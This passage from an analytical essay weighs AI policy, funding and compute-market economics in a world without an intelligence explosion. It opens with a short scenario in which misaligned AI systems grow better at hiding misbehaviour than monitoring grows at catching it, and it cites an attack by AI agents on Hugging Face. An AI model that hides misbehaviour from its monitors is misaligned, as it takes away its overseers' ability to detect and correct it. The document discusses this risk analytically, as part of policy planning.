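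**Misaligned systems** can also become dangerous through steady improvement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a period when the loop gain was only about 0.5, by rough estimates. If models get better at hiding misbehaviour each year and monitoring improves more slowly, people could lose control without a sudden jump. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the true risk might be zero, and they think further research could establish whether it is. This uncertainty is a reason to do the research, and gradual progress would give researchers more systems to study.

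### Which of GovAI's recommendations depend on an explosion

GovAI's paper was written to prepare governments for an intelligence explosion, but most of its recommendations would be useful without one.

| Recommendation | Value if no explosion occurs |
|---|---|
| Put auditors inside AI companies and require reports on automation, progress and spending | High, since governments need these data to know whether an explosion is likely |
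| Set safety requirements, isolate AI research from outside networks and share reports of incidents internationally | High, as the Hugging Face attack illustrates |
| Ensure that AI follows the law, and help citizens and branches of government to contest harmful uses | High, especially against concentrated power |
| Prepare for cyberattacks, biological threats, job losses and loss of control | High, with more time to rehearse |
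| Monitor risky experiments and be able to shut them down | Moderate, because mistakes would usually develop more slowly |
| Negotiate agreements to pace progress and develop ways to verify them | Moderate, because countries might want to slow down for other reasons |
| Set a speed limit on the growth of capabilities | Low if progress never reaches the limit, but the cost is then low as well |
| Clarify how military deterrence would apply around an explosion | Low, apart from reducing misunderstandings between rivals |

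Some policies are worth considering even if they would help only in an explosion, because they would burden companies little otherwise. For example, if a government set a speed limit that allowed capabilities to grow at up to three times their historical pace, companies would face little more than paperwork until progress became that fast. A ban on large training runs, by contrast, would restrict companies just as much whether or not an explosion was coming.

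Other proposals are similarly mixed. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends government research programmes on verifying AI agreements, alongside more investment in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The security investments would also help against human attackers. The usefulness of verification research depends more on whether countries will want an agreement, which they might in any of the futures except a plateau.

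### What capabilities research would turn to

*OpenAI Sets Fully Automated AI Researcher as 'North Star' Goal* describes automated research as OpenAI's top internal priority. Arnett (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that the company planned an "intern" by September 2026 and a system of many agents by 2028. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, which it defined as carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It expects to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

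AI research agents still need a good deal of human help. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that by November agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

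Open-ended research seems harder still. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI models received the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The models had to design and run their own studies, which the human researchers then graded. The models handled much of the engineering but failed badly at the research, partly because they kept following approaches that had obviously stopped working.

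Automated research would still have value if an explosion proved impossible. Raising the loop gain from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, would make progress 25% faster. But a company could no longer justify putting automated research ahead of everything else by arguing that it would soon solve all the other problems. The company would have to compare it with direct work on the weaknesses that keep AI from being useful.

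One of those weaknesses is the need for large amounts of data. Suppose a model needs 10,000 worked examples to learn an insurance job, and a firm produces 500 a year. Collecting enough would take twenty years, or about ten weeks if better methods let the model learn from 100 examples. Such progress would matter most in work where nobody can write practice problems with checkable answers. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that there may be no single breakthrough, since today's models already learn some tasks from a few examples in a prompt but fail to learn others.

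Broad automation also requires reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a job of 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% a step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A small improvement on a benchmark can therefore turn an agent that needs constant supervision into one that a firm can use. Researchers would also have to adapt models to each industry, because much of what an organisation knows is only in its employees' heads, and it may not want to share the rest.

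The balance of research priorities would depend on why no explosion had occurred. If AI sped up only coding and mathematics, companies could use this cheap labour to build simulations and better tools for collecting data. After a plateau, they would have more reason to look for an entirely different kind of AI. If the software loop alone proved too weak, automating engineering and factory work might speed up progress more than automating AI research, because it would strengthen the chip loops that Forethought describes.

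### When explosion-only work still deserves funding

Suppose a foundation has $10 million for reducing the risk of catastrophe. It could spend the money on work that is useful only in an explosion, such as planning for deterrence, which reduces the risk by 10 units if an explosion occurs and by nothing otherwise. Or it could spend it on general work such as cybersecurity, which reduces the risk by 2 units in an explosion and by 3 without one. If p is the probability of an explosion, the first option is better when

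10p > 2p + 3(1 − p)

or when p is above 3/11, about 27%.

The foundation can fund both kinds of work, and the first million dollars spent on either probably achieves more than the tenth. A simple model assumes that each doubling of spending on a kind of work adds the same benefit. The best plan then divides the money in proportion to the two sides of the inequality above.

The general work may also be easier to postpone, because people have more years to do it if no explosion occurs. If others would eventually produce two-thirds of its benefit anyway, doing it now adds only 1 unit in a world without an explosion. Explosion-only work then becomes the better choice once the probability of an explosion exceeds 11%, rather than 27%.

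| Probability of an explosion | Share for explosion-only work | Share if others would do most of the general work later |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 16% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 26% | 48% |
| 25% | 48% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 77% |

So someone nearly as sceptical as Thorstad might still give explosion-only work a small share, while someone who thinks an explosion is as likely as not should also fund general work. These shares are sensitive to the payoffs, which are invented. If explosion-only work reduced the risk by only 3 units in an explosion, its share of the money at a 10% probability of an explosion would fall from 26% to 9%.

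The probability of an explosion depends on how it is defined. Davidson's older estimates, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gave about a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to all of it in under a year, and about a 10% chance of the same change within AI research alone. In the table's middle column, switching from the first definition to the second cuts the share for explosion-only work from 48% to 26%.

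Some preparations could also do harm if no explosion came. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a runaway system, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. If the explosion-only option increased risk by 1 unit in a world without an explosion, it would be worse than doing nothing when the probability of an explosion is below 9%, and worse than the general work when that probability is below 33%.

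The research organisation RAND advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how AI will develop (strategy summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). This makes most sense for preparations that take a long time. If a method for verifying treaties takes five years to develop, starting when an explosion begins is too late. A briefing for ministers takes a month and can wait for a warning, if someone is measuring the feedback loop closely enough to give one.

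## Demand for computing if no explosion occurs

Data centres take years to build, so companies must decide how much computing to buy before anyone knows whether AI research will speed itself up. If it doesn't, demand for chips will depend on what prevented it.

| What stops the loop | Computing for research and training | Computing for running models | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few chips | Stays high, because further gains require more chips | Competes with research for the same chips | High for as long as companies can pay |
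| Too little data | Falls once larger runs on the same data bring little | Depends on how much people use the models | Could rise or fall |
| Too few new ideas | Rises steeply while companies try to keep up the pace, then stops growing when budgets run out | Depends on how much people use the models | Rises at first, then depends on use |

Chip makers have the least to fear from the first case. If AI researchers can't make up for missing experiments, companies will keep bidding for hardware, as they already do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, and in November Epoch AI still described demand as exceeding supply.

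A shortage of data would take longer to reduce demand, because larger models can keep learning from the same text for a few years. Companies would also use some of their computing power to generate practice tasks and check the answers.

If new ideas become harder to find, demand for research computing rises sharply at first. Suppose the return to research falls from 1 to 0.5. Research effort then has to grow ninefold a year, instead of threefold, to keep efficiency tripling every year. At constant prices, a company that spends $10 billion on research in the first year would need $90 billion in the second, $810 billion in the third and over $7 trillion in the fourth. Cheaper chips would reduce these sums, but not by nearly enough, so the company would soon have to accept slower progress.

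### How companies divide their computing

How much demand would disappear depends partly on how much computing goes to research today. Epoch AI attributes $5 billion of the roughly $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on computing in 2024 to research and development, and $1.8 billion to inference. As noted earlier, 90% of the $5 billion went to work other than final training runs.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They probably account for a larger share of the calculations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

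OpenAI's spending on inference has grown faster than its spending on research since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between the two in 2025. Press reports put its total computing bill that year at $16 billion, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a projection of about $9 billion for research and development. That leaves about $7 billion for inference, almost four times as much as in 2024, while research spending less than doubled.

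If frontier research ended, most of the current demand for AI computing would probably remain. The five leading developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If the other four split theirs between research and other uses as OpenAI did, frontier research and training used less than a quarter of the world's total. The rest ran chatbots and coding agents, chose what to show people on social media, and served smaller AI companies. But this estimate covers only chips already running, and companies may have ordered many of their next chips for research.

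AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that in an intelligence explosion, a leading company with automated research would use only about 20% of its computing to serve outside customers. About 35% would go to experiments, 20% to generating training data and 5–10% to running the AI researchers. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction between 2024 and 2025, when inference rose from about a quarter of its spending to about half.

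### What slower growth in computing would delay

If chips limit AI progress, it slows whenever companies buy fewer of them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the size of this slowdown. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a given reliability.

In their model, computing helps in two ways. More training compute improves the next model directly, and more experimental compute leads to better algorithms. When both kinds of computing grow at the same steady rate, both effects are proportional to that rate, so

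future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If growth in computing halves, the rate of progress halves too. If the time horizon is one working day and doubles every seven months, it reaches a working month after about two and a half years. If computing grows at half the rate, the same progress takes about five years.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

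These dates already look too late, because time horizons have recently grown much faster than the seven-month doubling in the forecast. The proportional relationship is more useful than the dates, though the evidence for it is limited. It comes from a comparison of models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. More training compute lengthened the time horizon at a similar rate in both, but with some sign of levelling off in the largest models. If the levelling off is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

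The model also treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. It is therefore a fair guide only if a limited supply of chips is what prevents an explosion. Adding human researchers as an input changes little, since halving the growth of computing would still slow progress by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

### When spending reaches the size of the economy

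OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI, the leading companies could sustain this growth for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a share of 20% becomes about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

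For the total supply of computing to quadruple each year, spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI expects this spending to be around $1 trillion in 2027, a little under 1% of world output. If it only doubled each year, it would reach $32 trillion in 2032, roughly a quarter of world output, and would exceed world output by 2035.

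AI may not raise productivity fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility "running out of GDP", after a forthcoming paper by one of them, the economist Basil Halperin. An explosion could prevent this by making the economy grow much faster. Without one, today's growth in computing almost certainly has to end within a decade.

Growth in computing will probably slow earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors who are unsure of their returns will build in steps and check the results of each before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to complete. *Slowdown After 2028* expects funding to sustain the present pace only until about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then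 take until about 2050.

The stock of computing can keep growing even when growth in spending slows. Suppose companies have been adding 2.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, and their annual spending then stops growing. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past, and nobody retires old ones, the stock still grows by 78% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third.

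Progress would continue too, but more slowly. OpenAI's computing and its models' time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so in the third year time horizons would double about every 21 months. A chip maker's revenue, however, would stop growing after a period of rapid growth.

### Falling costs and growing use

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a great deal between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for a harder set.

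Total spending is the number of tasks multiplied by the cost of each, so after a 13-fold fall in the cost per task, spending rises only if people have AI do more than 13 times as many tasks. If part of that fall comes from chips that are 30% more cost-effective, each task needs about a tenth of the computing it did before, so demand for computing rises once the number of tasks grows more than tenfold.

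Whether total spending on computing rises or falls depends on how strongly use responds to price. If each 1% fall in price raises use by about 1.2%, a 13-fold fall multiplies use by about 22 and raises spending by two-thirds. If each 1% fall raises use by only 0.8%, spending drops by 40%.

So far, growth in the use of computing has outweighed the savings from efficiency. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases demand for it. Import AI reports economists' estimate that the US AI economy is growing by 2,000% a year, or 21-fold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows Anthropic's spending on computing growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* predicts that better algorithms will keep raising this spending, even as a share of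 the economy.

Much of that growth, however, has come from models that can do new things. The 13-fold figure applies to a fixed level of ability, but few customers stay at a fixed level. When last year's best model becomes cheap, many move to this year's and give it longer and harder jobs.

A plateau would end this upgrading. If an insurer already used AI to process all of its million claims a year, a lower price wouldn't give it more claims to process, so its spending on AI would fall with the price. Total demand would then rise only while other firms were still adopting AI or finding new uses for it. That could take decades in slow-moving industries, which would give chip makers steady demand but not the rapid growth of recent years.

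If algorithms also stopped improving, each task would keep needing the same amount of computing, so demand for chips would rise with use, however slowly use grew. Inference could therefore require more chips than it would if models needed steadily less computing per task but became no more capable.

Some customers are already concerned about how much they spend on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which found that "the value didn't arrive" after the companies invested in AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called concern over costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Spending has kept growing since the article appeared in June, but a company that sees no benefit from AI is unlikely to buy 13 times as much of it just because it costs less.

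### Whether revenue can pay for the data centres

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives capital spending plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These total about $740 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs $148 billion a year. If half of revenue remains after electricity, staff and other running costs, the companies need about $296 billion of revenue a year to cover that cost.

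This calculation leaves out a good deal, and the omissions don't all point the same way.

| Assumption | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| Simple case: five years, 50% margin | $296 billion |
| Margin of 35% | $423 billion |
| Investors also require a 10% annual return | $390 billion |
| 40% of the money goes on buildings that last 20 years | $207 billion |
| The companies spend $740 billion every year, after five years | $1,480 billion |

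The last row matters most, because the simple case covers only one year's purchases. After five years of equal spending, the companies are paying off five sets of equipment at once. The table also includes warehouses and other projects that have little to do with AI, and leaves out AI data centres that other companies build. Some of the benefit does not appear as AI revenue. Meta, for instance, uses its chips partly to choose posts and advertisements, so it earns the money back from advertisers.

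Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its filing to go public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Sacra, a research firm, estimates that the company's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, which was almost $10 billion. That makes about $17 billion for the quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate. If OpenAI had the same revenue, the two would bring in about $136 billion a year, less than half of the simple requirement and less than a tenth of the figure in the last row.

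The gap is large but could close without an explosion. From that starting point, revenue would pass $296 billion after a little more than one doubling. Reaching $1,480 billion would take three and a half doublings, which is plausible if businesses adopt AI widely but much less plausible if models stop improving soon.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates how much productivity managers must expect for the spending to make sense. In its model, the capital a company wants is proportional to its sector's productivity. The investment projected up to 2027 is worthwhile if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its old level. That single jump would add a total of about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030. In the most extreme scenario, further jumps bring the total to 58 points.

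Current investment therefore suggests that managers expect a boom far larger than most economists' task-by-task estimates, but not that they expect an explosion. They could all be wrong, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s when they built far more fibre-optic cable than customers then needed. Investment in that boom peaked at about 1.5% of US output, compared with a forecast of 2.4% for AI infrastructure in 2026.

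### Who would bear the losses

Share prices can reflect the chance of an intelligence explosion even if demand for data centres doesn't depend on one. Suppose investors think a company would be worth $3 trillion after an explosion and $500 billion without one. If they put the chance of an explosion at 20%, they value the company at $1 trillion. Convincing evidence that none is coming would halve its value, even if its sales were growing as planned.

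*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If the feedback loop proved too weak for everyone, Anthropic wouldn't fall behind, but it would have less to set it apart from cheaper competitors.

PitchBook (2026) calculates that to justify a $965 billion valuation, Anthropic needs $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 and a margin of 40–50% after the direct costs of serving customers. From the third quarter's revenue rate, it would need to grow only 50–60% a year, much less than it has so far. The margin may be harder to keep, because if progress plateaus, rivals catch up and prices fall. PitchBook estimates that with a margin below 35%, Anthropic would be worth 70–81% less, a loss of roughly $700 billion for its shareholders.

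Shareholders in the AI companies, including employees who own stock, would lose money first. The companies that own the chips would be next, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) uses a lower figure of $441 billion. By either figure, Anthropic has to earn most of the money it has promised to pay.

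If an AI company couldn't pay for the computing it had committed to use, Amazon and Google would have to find other customers. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of $285 billion for Amazon's capital spending in 2027 partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use Amazon's chips. By March 2026, Microsoft had signed leases worth $196.6 billion that hadn't yet begun, and it would owe that rent even if demand fell.

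Large, profitable companies could absorb heavy losses, though AI spending already takes most of their operating profits. Companies that borrowed to build, and their lenders, would be in more danger. Oracle, for example, arranged $50 billion of financing in February 2026 for the following year's construction. Customers could gain, since owners of idle chips would rent them out at whatever price they could get. Researchers might then afford experiments that are too expensive today.

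### What export controls would be worth

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep its lead in AI. Like a company's lead over its rivals, a country's lead of a few months is worth much less without an explosion.

Export controls keep most of their value if the supply of chips limits AI progress. Chinese companies would need more hardware for every further gain, and the United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. The controls would become less useful as China learned to make better chips, and gradual AI progress would give China more time to do so.

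If ideas or data limit progress, a company that is behind can catch up with much less computing. Denain and Wu point out that the leaders spend most of their research budget finding out what works, so a competitor that learned this could, in principle, repeat the result for little more than the cost of the final run. Their evidence is mixed. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of copying from Claude through more than 13 million exchanges, spent an unusually large share on final runs, but Z.ai did not.

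In October, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. If the leaders stopped improving and Z.ai kept its pace, Z.ai would catch up in hacking in about half a year. Preventing rivals from training on American models' answers would then do more to preserve a lead than restricting chips.

Chip controls would still limit how many copies of a model a country could run. If two countries had equally good models, the one with a seventh of the other's computing could supply AI to far fewer of its businesses, or run far fewer agents searching for weaknesses in other countries' software. If AI progress levelled off, the controls would mainly restrict how widely China could use AI, and would do little to keep its best models worse than America's.
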